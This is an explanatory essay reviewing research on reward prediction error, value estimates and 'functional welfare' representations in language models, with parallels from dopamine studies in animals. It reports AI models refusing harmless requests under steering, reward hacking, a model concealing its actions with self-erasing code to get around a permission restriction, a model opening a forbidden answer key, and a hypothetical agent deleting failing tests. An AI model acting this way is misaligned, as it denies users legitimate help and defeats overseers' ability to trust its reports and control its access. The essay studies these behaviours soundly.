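A constant excess in the critic's estimates does not cancel out across actions when some end the task and others continue it. Suppose an experimenter keeps the critic's estimate 0.4 too high in every unfinished state, with γ set to 1. If the actor continues, the excess appears in both V(s′) and V(s) and drops out of the temporal-difference error. If the actor hands in its work, there is no next state, so the error is 0.4 lower than it should be. Training would then push the actor to keep working when it ought to finish, even though it never uses the critic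 to choose actions.

Actors and critics often share most of a neural network. Changing the critic's final output does not affect the actor, but steering usually alters activations in an earlier layer that both may use. If steering along a value direction changes behaviour, some computation that affects the policy must be sensitive to that direction. But the direction may also carry other information, so this would not by itself show that the policy uses an estimate of value.

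Experiments on mice suggest that brains also contain value signals that affect learning without affecting the current choice. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020) trained mice to turn a wheel to show whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or right. Correct answers on one side earned twice as much water, and that side changed from time to time. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked the predicted value of the mouse's choice.

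The experimenters used light to suppress this area for 450 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, which had no significant effect on the mouse's current choice. When they did this throughout a block of trials, however, the mice shifted more strongly towards the side with more water. The equations predict this shift. If the water is worth 1 and the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the error rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the mouse learns more from the same reward. The parallel with actor-critic training is only partial, because other learned values did guide the choice in the model that Lak and colleagues fitted to the mice.

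### An error that prediction cannot cancel

Steering the prediction error works through learning, so its effect can remain after the steering stops.

Addiction is a model of what happens when the reward prediction error is false. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes recordings from monkeys in which most of the dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not respond to a fully expected reward. The review credits these recordings with establishing the idea that dopamine carries the prediction error. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, even when nothing has gone better than expected.

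David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), added this effect to the usual equation. Leaving out the discount for delay, his error is

δ = max(R + V(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

R is the ordinary reward, V(s) is the value of the state that leads to the drug, and D is the increase in dopamine that the drug causes. Normally, V(s) rises until it cancels the reward and the error reaches zero. In this equation, the error can never fall below D, so each dose raises V(s) again.

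Suppose an action brings no reward and leads nowhere useful, but an experimenter adds an error of 1 each time the agent takes it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the action's estimated value rises by 0.1 per repetition. The table compares this with a version that adds the same error without the floor, so a higher estimate can gradually cancel the added error.

| Repetitions | Value with Redish's floor | Value without the floor |
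| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

If the agent has an honest alternative worth 0.6, the worthless action's learned value matches it on the sixth repetition and exceeds it on the seventh. Without the floor, the value exceeds 0.6 on the ninth repetition and levels off at 1. In both cases, random exploration, an experimenter or something else has to make the agent repeat the action while it still looks worse. If the false error stops after the seventh repetition, the value falls to 0.63 on the next attempt and 0.57 on the one after, so the preference outlasts the steering only briefly. Redish notes that this simple decay is a poor model of how animals unlearn a reward, partly because dopamine neurons respond much less strongly to a missing reward than to an unexpected one.

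Redish's simulations used a drug with an ordinary reward of 1 and a much smaller D of 0.025. The simulated agents chose the drug more often as they gained experience with it, but a larger alternative reward still drew them away. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain would grow without limit. When he made the effect of dopamine shrink by 1% with each dose, the values stayed finite and the agents behaved similarly. The review *Disordered gambling* reports that in animals that give themselves cocaine, both the cue and the drug produce dopamine responses, as Redish predicted, but it describes tests of the model in humans as more equivocal.

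### False surprises in rats

Redish's model predicts that a false prediction error should prevent blocking. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested the mechanism in rats, using light instead of a drug. They gave some of the rats a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, so that a laser pulse through an optical fibre made the neurons fire.

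The rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port. For the next four days, the experimenters paired the sound with a flashing lamp and kept the reward the same. Rats normally learn little about the lamp because the sound already predicts the sugar. One group received a one-second train of laser pulses with each delivery of sugar. A second group received the pulses between trials, and a third received them with the sugar but lacked the protein.

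A day later, the experimenters showed the lamp alone. On the first trial, rats that had received the stimulation with the sugar spent significantly more time at the port than either control group, so they had learned about a cue that should have produced no learning. The effect was short-lived, and the overall difference across three trials narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Steinberg and colleagues also stimulated the neurons when an expected reward failed to arrive. They replaced the sugar with water in one test and gave nothing in another. Rats that received the stimulation when they expected sugar kept going to the port more than the controls did, although less than before the sugar stopped. They were still quicker to go the next day, without stimulation. The false error had partly prevented them from learning that the reward was gone.

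The experimenters tested whether the stimulation had made the sugar more valuable to the rats. They paired the stimulation with one of two sugar solutions, one flavoured with grape and the other with tropical punch. The rats did not come to prefer the paired flavour, which supports the explanation that the stimulation acted as a prediction error.

It is less certain what the animals learn from such an error. In the three rat experiments reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, stimulation made rats connect a cue with what followed it, but the cue did not gain value of its own. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, monkeys that received stimulation along with juice came to prefer the associated image within 20 to 25 repetitions. A false error may therefore change what an animal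 expects to happen next, how much it values an option, or both.

### What steering should do on this view

If reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal, steering a value estimate should change behaviour only if the policy uses that estimate. Byrnes's planner would respond immediately, but a policy with a separate critic would behave as before. A coding agent whose goal is working code could also respond, if it used its estimated chance of success to decide whether to run the tests again, so a response would not prove that the agent's goal is reward.

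False prediction errors should matter only while a model is still learning. During training, they could change the weights and so affect every later conversation. A deployed model can learn only within its context, as Llama did in the left-or-right game. A false prediction error early in such a game could change the model's later choices, but it should not affect a new conversation.

An experimenter could test this by steering the error for the first few rounds and then stopping. They would need to compare the model's later choices with those of an unsteered model that has the same record of moves and points, because different text could change the choices by itself. The model also reuses stored activations from earlier tokens, so some of the steering's effect could remain without any learning. Steering with a random vector in the same rounds, the usual control, would help detect this.

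## The view that models track how well things are going, and its critics

A model that does not pursue reward could still track how well its work is going. The coding agent needs some estimate of this to decide whether to try another repair or hand the task back. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) argue in *How's it going?* that language models have such an estimate before reinforcement learning begins, and that reinforcement learning uses it. They call it a representation of functional welfare. "Welfare" means how well or badly things are going for a system relative to its goals, and "functional" limits the claim to effects on behaviour. They do not claim that a model experiences anything.

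### The emoji maze

Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. But insecure code is already associated with carelessness and malice in the text the model learned from, so it is hard to tell what the reward itself contributed. Han and his co-authors wanted to train models on something with as few associations as possible.

They built a maze out of three emoji: a triangular ruler, a card index and a receipt. At each step the model chooses one of four compass directions. It is rewarded for reaching the ruler and punished for reaching the card index, and the receipts form the path between them. Africa's replication of the study, *functional-wellbeing*, assigns +20 to the ruler, −10 to the card index and −0.1 to each step on a receipt, so reaching the ruler after thirty receipts gives a total of about 17.

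After training, the researchers averaged the model's activations over choices that led to each kind of tile. With g for the ruler's average, m for the card index's and p for the receipt's, the two vectors are

reward vector = g − (m + p)/2

punishment vector = m − (g + p)/2

They compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Africa gives the original result as −0.85, an angle of about 148 degrees. The replication found −0.86 in Qwen3-14B, −0.54 in the smaller Qwen3-4B and +0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B, which had not mastered the maze. The similarity in Qwen3-14B was +0.15 early in training, so the vectors moved toward opposite directions as the model learned.

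Part of this opposition comes from the arithmetic, because calculating each vector involves subtracting some of the other's average. If the three averages formed an equilateral triangle, the cosine would be −0.5. The result for Qwen3-4B is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the results near −0.85 are much stronger. The original researchers also tried subtracting only the receipts' average, giving g − p and m − p. An equilateral triangle would then produce a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. The receipts' average therefore lies between those for reward and punishment, though not on a straight line.

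The card index emoji might have a negative association that the ruler emoji lacks, so the researchers swapped which one brought reward and which brought punishment. The effects followed the reward. Han and colleagues report that the effects also held across model sizes, model families and training algorithms. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs, so reward is apparently not the only way to activate this direction.

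### The vectors outside the maze

Multiplying a vector by the matrix a model uses to score its next word shows which words the vector promotes. The punishment vector promoted words for failure and impossibility and pointed in a similar direction to the model's representations of negative emotions. Vectors the researchers extracted the same way before maze training had little of this structure.

Han and his co-authors then used the vectors to steer models on tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment vector made models report negative feelings and express more uncertainty. It also made them backtrack pathologically, repeatedly abandoning their own reasoning, and refuse harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. If the invoice agent responded the same way, the punishment vector might lead it to rewrite a correct date function several times and then decline to continue.

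The same vectors had these effects in models that had never seen the maze, including models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The direction must therefore have been connected to doubt and refusal before maze training. In a model without maze training, the direction did not distinguish the ruler emoji from the card index emoji, presumably because the model had no reason to prefer either. Maze training seems to have attached the two emoji to an existing distinction between success and failure. If so, other rewarded events could become attached to it too, and an experimenter could steer a model along it without any reward training.

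The researchers also tested whether the direction tracks success outside the maze. On mathematics problems and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, activations lay on average further towards reward when the model answered correctly and further towards punishment when it answered wrongly. This remained true among answers given with similar confidence, which suggests that the direction doesn't measure confidence alone.

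The maze does not show whether the direction represents value or prediction error, because both are higher when the model is about to step onto the ruler than when it is about to step onto the card index. The exception is when the model had fully expected to reach the ruler, in which case its prediction error need not be higher.

### What a low state predicts

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, object that this definition makes functional welfare too easy to attribute. Any model that represents itself as failing is in a low state, which is little help in predicting what it will do next. It might cheat, give up or become more cautious.

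*AI Wellbeing* uses a broader concept, functional wellbeing, based on whether models behave as though some things are good for them and others bad. For example, models try to end bad experiences when they can. Jhaveri and her co-authors combine the two ideas by defining functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with a model's representation of its progress towards its goals. An estimate of failure is not enough on its own, because the model's behaviours or dispositions must change with it.

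The post *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* points out that the maze axis combines a record of whether the model is succeeding with the model's reactions to failure. Steering a model along the whole axis changes both, but designers might want to reduce reactions such as refusing harmless requests while keeping the record accurate.

### Confidence in the current approach

Jiang and colleagues interpret their value axis more narrowly, as the model's confidence in its current course. Steering along it also changes backtracking and stated confidence, and they say their findings align with those from the maze. But similar effects do not establish that the two directions are the same.

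Confidence could explain many of the maze study's results. A model with low confidence in its approach might backtrack, hedge and decline. Even the refusals might fit, since Jiang and his co-authors found that Qwen3-8B, after post-training, had low values for politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The negative feelings are harder to explain this way, although people often write about doubt and failure in gloomy language, and a model could have learned that association.

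The finding about equally confident answers counts against the simplest version of this explanation. However, a model might have a more accurate internal estimate of whether it is right than the confidence measure used to group its answers. For example, among answers given with 90% confidence, the internal estimate might average 95% for the right ones and 70% for the wrong ones. The axis could then be tracking that estimate.

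Confidence in an approach differs from prospects for a goal when an agent is sure that it will fail. Suppose the invoice agent correctly works out that two of its tests contradict each other. It should be confident in its diagnosis but pessimistic about passing the tests. Comparing the maze axis with the value axis at that moment would be a more direct test than asking the model questions it does or doesn't know the answer to.

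### Emotions or situations

The maze vectors resemble emotion vectors, and researchers still disagree about what emotion vectors represent. Anthropic researchers built 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about human emotions. The company later used the method in its system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) compares two explanations of the results.

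The functional-emotion explanation is that a representation of desperation narrows the options a model considers and pushes it towards extreme measures. The alternative is that the model represents its situation, such as how constrained it is and whether anyone is watching, and continues in a way that fits that situation. Human writers describe a person with no good options as desperate, so a desperation vector would capture part of the situation without causing the behaviour.

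In one episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The desperation vector rose during its genuine attempts, fell when it settled on the trivial trick of setting the free variables to zero, and briefly rose again when it doubted the trick. Vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented its final, incorrect proof. Peiris finds these positive emotions odd because the model had achieved nothing, and thinks they fit better with the situation of presenting finished work. But a person who wrongly believes a proof is correct will also feel satisfied. If functional welfare depends on how well the model represents itself as doing, the model can mistakenly be satisfied with a wrong proof.

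Other evidence fits the situation explanation better. Vectors for positive emotions made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions made it less likely. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both place the model in a situation that calls for care. In the earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's tone also did not always match its behaviour. Steering toward desperation increased reward hacking while the model's writing stayed composed, whereas steering away from calm increased it with outbursts in capital letters.

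Peiris proposes applying emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. In one, it used self-erasing code to get around a restriction on its permissions. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes found active features for concealment and strategic manipulation, but did not report emotion readings. If those readings were flat, a monitor that watched only for distress would miss this kind of misbehaviour. Emotion vectors could still be relevant elsewhere, since desperation could contribute to reward hacking even if it plays no part in concealment.

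The neutral emoji do not settle this dispute, because reaching a goal and running into a penalty are still different situations even when the symbols have no associations. A representation of having no way forward could promote words for impossibility and lead to backtracking and refusal, as the punishment vector does. The two accounts may overlap here, because "things are going badly for my goals" itself describes a situation. They differ on whether this one feature accounts for the behaviour or is only part of a larger set.

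Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tried to separate the two in their task-badness vector. The "mood" part, which they could reconstruct from 53 emotion directions, made up 34% of the vector's squared length and most resembled desperation, shame, frustration and being overwhelmed. The remaining 66% was closer to a vector for impossible tasks. At equal strength, subtracting the mood part reduced cheating more than subtracting the rest. This favours an emotional explanation, but only if the 53 directions represent emotions and not the situations in which people have them.

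### Fitting the measure to the model

The broadest objection is to measuring welfare in AI systems at all. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers can change both the model and the measure until the two agree. If expressions of distress count as evidence of low welfare, training can increase or remove them. They cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on about 600 questions and answers asserting that it was conscious also shifted its preferences on 20 other subjects, including shutdown and the privacy of its thoughts. A single system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, had similar effects.

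Researchers can also choose measures that suit a given model. Similarly, many fish fail a test that requires pain circuitry like a human's, but pass one that requires lasting reactions to injury that painkillers reduce. The choice of test doesn't change the fish's body, but an AI developer can change the model as well as the test.

A mistaken welfare measure may also go unnoticed. When Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, a lawsuit and settlement forced changes. A wrong welfare score may not prompt any similar correction. Agreement between several measures doesn't solve the problem, because training can change them all together. In their conference slides, Xiao and colleagues contrast this with people, who can fake a questionnaire but cannot also change their stress hormones, brain scans and behaviour to match.

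In the maze study, adding the punishment vector makes a model report negative feelings without any change in its circumstances, so those reports cannot independently confirm that the vector represents welfare. A direction's causal effect is not enough evidence either. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which a search for directions with strong causal effects also found them for arbitrary control tasks. The maze vectors are less prone to this problem because they come from a simple difference of averages and because they affected tasks that the researchers had not used to build them.

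The objection is strongest against claims about moral welfare, and the critics who raise it take no position on whether AI systems have inner states. Claims about functional welfare can be checked in part against facts that don't depend on anyone's view of welfare, such as whether a model answered a mathematics problem correctly or opened a forbidden file. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare exists only to the extent that it helps explain and predict behaviour. They propose testing whether several indicators move together, whether the state predicts behaviour in new settings, and whether training that appears to change the state still has an effect when the original and retrained models receive exactly the same conversation.

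Jhaveri's team tried these tests on Google's Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly rejecting its answers. Another language model rated the frustration in its replies from 0 to 10. Four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests raised the rating by 4.25 points compared with matched conversations, and the rating rose in all twelve scenarios. Readings from a replicated version of the maze axis also moved towards distress. However, the worst settings differed from one indicator to another, and the model's own reports of negative feeling stayed high after the rated frustration had disappeared. The team concluded that they were observing a family of related states.

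After seven rejections, Gemma misbehaved 65% of the time when it had a chance to, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. A stronger frustration signal in the model's activations just beforehand helped predict misbehaviour, even after the researchers controlled for the number of rejections. An increase of one standard deviation in the signal multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. But steering towards desperation did not increase misbehaviour. It lowered it by 4.0 percentage points, about the same as a random vector (4.2). Because the steering doses were small, this is only weak evidence against the state causing misbehaviour, though the predictive link alone cannot establish a causal effect.

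Fine-tuned versions of Gemma misbehaved less than the original even when they continued the same conversations. Training on calmly or neutrally narrated solutions reduced misbehaviour about as much after neutral replies as after rejections, so most of the improvement had little to do with failure. Two other kinds of training reduced the extra misbehaviour caused by rejection but made the model worse at correcting errors. *Desiderata* describes this danger, although the result does not show that the model had stopped registering its mistakes.

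### Task badness and the value axis

If all these directions measured how well things were going, task badness and the value axis should point in roughly opposite directions. To check, Fischl-Lanzoni's team built a value axis by Jiang's method and found that its cosine similarity with task badness was close to zero. The same was true of another axis they based on models' ratings of themselves.

The task badness and value directions may represent different things. Task badness rises as failures accumulate, while value concerns the prospects of the current strategy. If the invoice agent fails nine times and then finds the real bug, its prospects are good despite its poor record. If it is just starting an impossible task, it has no chance of success even though it hasn't failed yet.

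Differences in how the vectors were built could also explain the result, as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues acknowledge. They used whole stories, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared words within a paragraph, so each vector could contain different artifacts. Fischl-Lanzoni's team also removed components common in neutral dialogue, which could have included something the two axes shared. Even one method can produce unrelated directions for the same quantity. In Qwen3-8B, the axes Jiang's team found before layer 13 were nearly at right angles to those found after it.

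A small shared signal would be easy to miss. Suppose each vector devotes a fraction c of its squared length to the same underlying signal, with opposite signs, and the remaining parts have nothing in common. Then

cosine similarity = −c

If the shared signal makes up 10% of each vector, the cosine is only −0.1. A cosine near zero therefore makes it unlikely that a shared signal dominates both vectors, but does not rule out a weaker one that still affects behaviour.

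The angle between two vectors also does not show whether their readings rise and fall together. Repeated failure could raise task badness and lower value even if the directions are at right angles. Measuring both in the same runs would test this, particularly when an agent has failed often but just found the answer, or has not yet failed but has no chance of succeeding. If task badness tracked past failures and the value axis tracked the chance of success, they would be different quantities. If both tracked past failures, or both tracked the chance of success, the near-zero cosine would probably result from how the vectors were constructed.

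### Raising and lowering the signal

Suppose the invoice agent has failed several times and can try another repair, delete the failing test, or hand the task back. The readings predict different results from steering the agent.

| Reading | If the signal rises | If the signal falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional welfare | Reports improve, and backtracking and refusal become rarer. The agent may also overlook failures. | Reports worsen, and backtracking and refusal become more common. The agent may cheat or give up. |
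| Confidence in the current approach | The agent continues with whatever it is doing. | The agent reconsiders and tries something else. |
| Type of situation | The agent acts as though it has a clear path, even if that path crosses a boundary. | The agent acts as though its options are narrowing, or as though it needs to take care, depending on the vector. |
| Adjustable welfare measure | Welfare scores improve, which says nothing about actual welfare. | Welfare scores worsen, with the same limitation. |

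Steering at different times could help distinguish functional welfare from confidence. If the signal is functional welfare, and a sense of failure pushes the agent towards cheating, raising the signal before the agent starts tampering should make tampering less likely, and raising it partway through might still lead the agent to stop. If the signal is confidence in the current approach, raising it during an honest repair should keep the agent honest for longer, but raising it after the agent has opened the test file should make the agent more likely to finish deleting the test. Lowering it at that point could bring the agent back to the repair.

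If the situation reading is right, steering should have less consistent effects. A distress vector might increase tampering in an agent that has run out of options but reduce it in one about to act recklessly. Steering might also make the agent write more calmly without changing what it does to the tests. An experiment therefore has to record edits to the test file directly. This also partly answers Xiao's objection, because steering can alter that record only by changing what the agent does.

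## Do language models compute expected reward and prediction error?

An experimenter can raise a model's estimate of its expected reward only if the model has such an estimate. Researchers look for one in three ways. In decoding, they train a small program called a probe to predict a quantity, such as the chance of success, from the model's activations. In ablation, they switch off the activations that seem to carry the quantity, usually by setting them to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. In steering, they increase or decrease those activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

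Decoding can show that a model's activations contain information about expected reward or prediction error, but the model may not use it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses ablation to test whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, and steering to test whether the feature is sufficient. The strongest results on prediction error and value in language models come from ablation.

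### A prediction-error feature in Llama

Demircan and colleagues reported early causal evidence in October 2024, using the left-or-right game, also called the two-step task. Llama 3 70B first chooses left or right, which leads to a state named "apple" or "orange" and gives no points. It then chooses left or right again and receives points. Each of the 100 runs had 30 rounds, and a random program chose the moves in the first seven so that Llama would see a range of results. The 70B model often learned the best route, while the 8B version performed at about chance.

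The unrewarded first step shows whether a player learns from future rewards. If an agent values its first move at 3 and arrives in a state where it expects 8 points, then with γ at 0.99 the prediction error is 0 + 0.99 × 8 − 3 = +4.92, so the value of the first move rises even though the move earned nothing. An agent that counted only immediate reward would have no reason to prefer either first move. Demircan's team fitted both kinds of agent to Llama's choices, and the one that looked ahead fitted better, scoring 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better). An agent that only repeated common moves scored 5,745, worse than chance.

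The researchers then searched Llama's activations for the error using sparse autoencoders. Each one learned to rebuild the residual stream from a list of feature strengths by minimising

(rebuilding error)² + β × (total feature strength)²

The second term keeps most features at zero, which encourages each remaining feature to represent something distinct. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers. The training data included games in which the rewards or routes changed halfway through, because such changes produce large prediction errors. The researchers calculated these errors from the fitted agent and compared them with every feature, but never gave them to the autoencoders.

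The best match was a feature in layer 34, whose correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error accounts for about a third of the variation. The feature also jumped when rewards or routes changed unexpectedly. However, in the preprint by Demircan and colleagues, the fitted agent averaged its error over the last four moves, a number the team chose because it fitted well. The feature may therefore track how surprising the recent rounds have been, or partly how many points they brought.

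To test whether Llama used the feature, the researchers rebuilt layer 34's activations before each choice with the feature set to zero. Llama earned significantly fewer points, and its choices looked less like the fitted agent's. Rebuilding the activations could itself have done some damage, so they also tried zeroing the layer 34 feature that correlated most weakly with the error. This did not make Llama's choices less like the agent's.

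These features cannot normally fall below zero, so a strength of zero may represent a very disappointing result rather than no surprise. The ablation shows that the feature matters to learning within the prompt, but ablating it may not be the same as holding the prediction error at zero.

Demircan's team also forced the feature to take negative values. The preprint describes clamping it at −10, while the final version describes scaling it by −10. Clamping would erase the feature's variation, whereas scaling would reverse and amplify it. After the intervention, features in later layers correlated much less with both values and prediction errors. This is consistent with a textbook agent, which uses the prediction error to update its values, but such a large change could also disturb later layers in other ways. The team measured activations, so the test did not show whether Llama came to prefer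 a different option.

### Other agents' rewards and no rewards at all

In a second task, Llama read the moves of an agent learning to reach a goal in a five-by-five grid. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. Llama predicted the agent's next move more accurately when the prompt gave the correct rewards than when it gave random ones, even though the moves were the same. Its later predictions were also less accurate when the researchers removed the rewards from the prompt.

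Some features correlated at 0.75 or more with the other agent's prediction error. Zeroing four of them, each in a different layer, made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while zeroing control features in the same layers had very little effect. This supports the result from the two-step task, but here the rewards went to the other agent. Llama can apparently track how well another agent is doing without pursuing that agent's reward.

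A third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 objects and predicted which object would come next. Temporal-difference learning can handle this if visits take the place of reward:

δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′) − M(s)

M(s) lists how often each object is expected to appear from now on, with later appearances counting for less. 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the present object and a 0 for every other. Llama's features correlated with these prediction errors at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simpler measure of how unlikely the latest step was. Zeroing the best-matching feature, in layer 64, lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest expected accuracy was 25%, because each object had four equally likely successors.

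Llama may therefore use this kind of learning for prediction in general, including prediction of reward. Demircan and co-authors trained separate autoencoders for each task, so their results do not show whether the same feature is involved in all three. Whether the prediction error is general or specific to reward matters for steering, because raising a general error might change what a model learns about its text without making its own success seem more surprising. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a signal of surprise about words. Steering towards high surprise made the model's next-word predictions more varied, with no reward involved.

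### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value and prediction error in models solving ordinary problems, mostly in mathematics. Their value probe is a small neural network that takes the activations from one layer and outputs an estimate of success, V. They trained it to reduce the squares of these errors:

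at the end of the answer: δ = r − V(s)

everywhere else: δ = γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training moves the probe's last estimate toward r and each earlier estimate toward the one after it. This is temporal-difference learning, but it is used to train the probe, so a successful probe does not show that the language model learns this way.

Xu and colleagues then pruned the probe. For each entry in the residual stream, they summed the absolute values of the probe's weights on that entry, then removed the entries with the smallest totals. They left the other weights unchanged. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the entries as with all of them. They call the remaining entries "value neurons" by analogy with the brain, though each is a position in a vector.

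The probe makes its prediction after the model has read the problem but before it starts answering. The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of problems, value neurons averaged 0.67 and the model's stated confidence averaged 0.52. Question length averaged 0.62, and for one small Qwen model it predicted success better than the value neurons on both sets. By the end of the answer, the value neurons' AUC was mostly above 0.8.

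Question length does well partly because it indicates difficulty, and difficulty could explain much of what probes find. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a much stronger signal in programming, with an AUC of 0.881 against 0.657 for prompt length. But prompts of the same length can differ in difficulty, so the probe could still be detecting difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations early in the reasoning add little to predictions across questions once the comparison includes difficulty, though they still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A coding agent needs this second kind of information to tell whether its current repair is working, because the task's difficulty stays the same throughout.

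Value neurons seem to exist before reinforcement learning, as Han's team found for the maze direction. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of value neurons in a base Qwen model with those in two versions trained by reinforcement learning. Each trained version shared about 44% of its value neurons with the base model, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

To find neurons for prediction error, the researchers measured how the chance of success changed during a solution. They had the model complete the same unfinished solution several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. For example, if 3 of 10 completions succeed when started before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed when started after it, the paragraph raised the chance of success by 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these changes from the model's average activations over each paragraph, using only changes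 greater than 0.3, and pruned it as before. They call the remaining entries "dopamine neurons".

One dopamine neuron in a 14B Qwen model peaked when the model found a crucial step in a problem it had seemed unlikely to solve, and dipped when the model made a mistake in a solution that had been going well. The overall match is much weaker, with the correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured changes averaging 0.28 across layers in the 7B model. A neuron that only responded to good steps and mistakes would also correlate with these changes, even if the model never compared the result with an earlier prediction.

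The signal is still useful. In one test, three models wrote four versions of each paragraph, and a program kept the one that the dopamine probe rated highest. Their average accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. The probe's readings affected the answers only because the program used them to choose paragraphs.

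### Removing the value neurons

Xu's team tested the value neurons more directly by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7B Qwen model. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of MATH500 problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Besides reducing accuracy on MATH500, zeroing value neurons in layer 2 lowered it by 40.2 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 16.0 points on ARC, a set of science questions. The smaller fall on ARC suggests that the ablation damaged some abilities more than others.

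These results show that the model needs something in those neurons to reason. But a model that had lost only its estimate of success should still be able to do arithmetic, though it might check its work too little or abandon good approaches. The fall to 1.2% suggests that this model also lost information needed for the calculations themselves. The results are not evidence that the model seeks a high estimate or would cheat to get one.

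One entry in the residual stream can contribute to many features, so Demircan's team used autoencoders instead of studying single entries. Zeroing an entry removes its contribution to all of those features. Some entries are much larger than others, so zeroing them changes the vector more. Xu and colleagues name large activations as a possible confound and are unsure whether probes trained on different attempts would pick the same neurons. They say an independent replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

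They partly tested the first confound by removing other parts of the model known to be unusually large or influential. In layer 2, zeroing value neurons lowered MATH500 accuracy by 38.2 points. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few entries that can dominate comparisons between vectors, lowered it by 9.4 points, and three other interventions of this kind changed it by 2 points or less. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result in layer 2. The comparison does not cover layer 5, where accuracy fell most.

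The evidence linking value neurons to dopamine neurons has a similar weakness. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of the 14B model shifted the peaks and dips of a dopamine neuron, while zeroing a random 20% had little effect. A prediction error should change when the prediction behind it is removed, so this result is consistent with a connection between the two. But removing just 1% of value neurons from a single layer severely impaired the 7B model, so a larger ablation might disrupt nearly any later activity that depends on following the problem.

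Replacing each value neuron's activity with its average would be a less disruptive test than setting it to zero. If the neurons encode an estimate of success, this should make the model worse at deciding when to check its work or start again, but it should still solve easy problems that need neither.

### When a model ignores the estimate

A probe can also be accurate and yet rely on activity that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. After separating the activations into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

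w = c / (v + λ/n)

Here c is the direction's covariance with the quantity (how much they vary together), v is the direction's variance, λ is a penalty on large weights, and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2, and another has a covariance of 0.01 and a variance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe gives far more weight to the direction that barely varies with the quantity. With λ/n set to 0.5, the weights become 0.4 and 0.02.

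Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with probes that predict well-known people's birth years from the model's activations. They replaced the activity along a probe's direction for one person with the activity for another, then checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The probe without a penalty had the lowest decoding error, but swapping along its direction left the swap error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty decoded birth years less accurately, but swapping along its direction reduced the swap error to 7.1.

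*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B with a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the features that most affected the model's answers. Removing 16 features that appeared in both groups changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 features aligned only with the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the intervention had not simply stopped it from answering.

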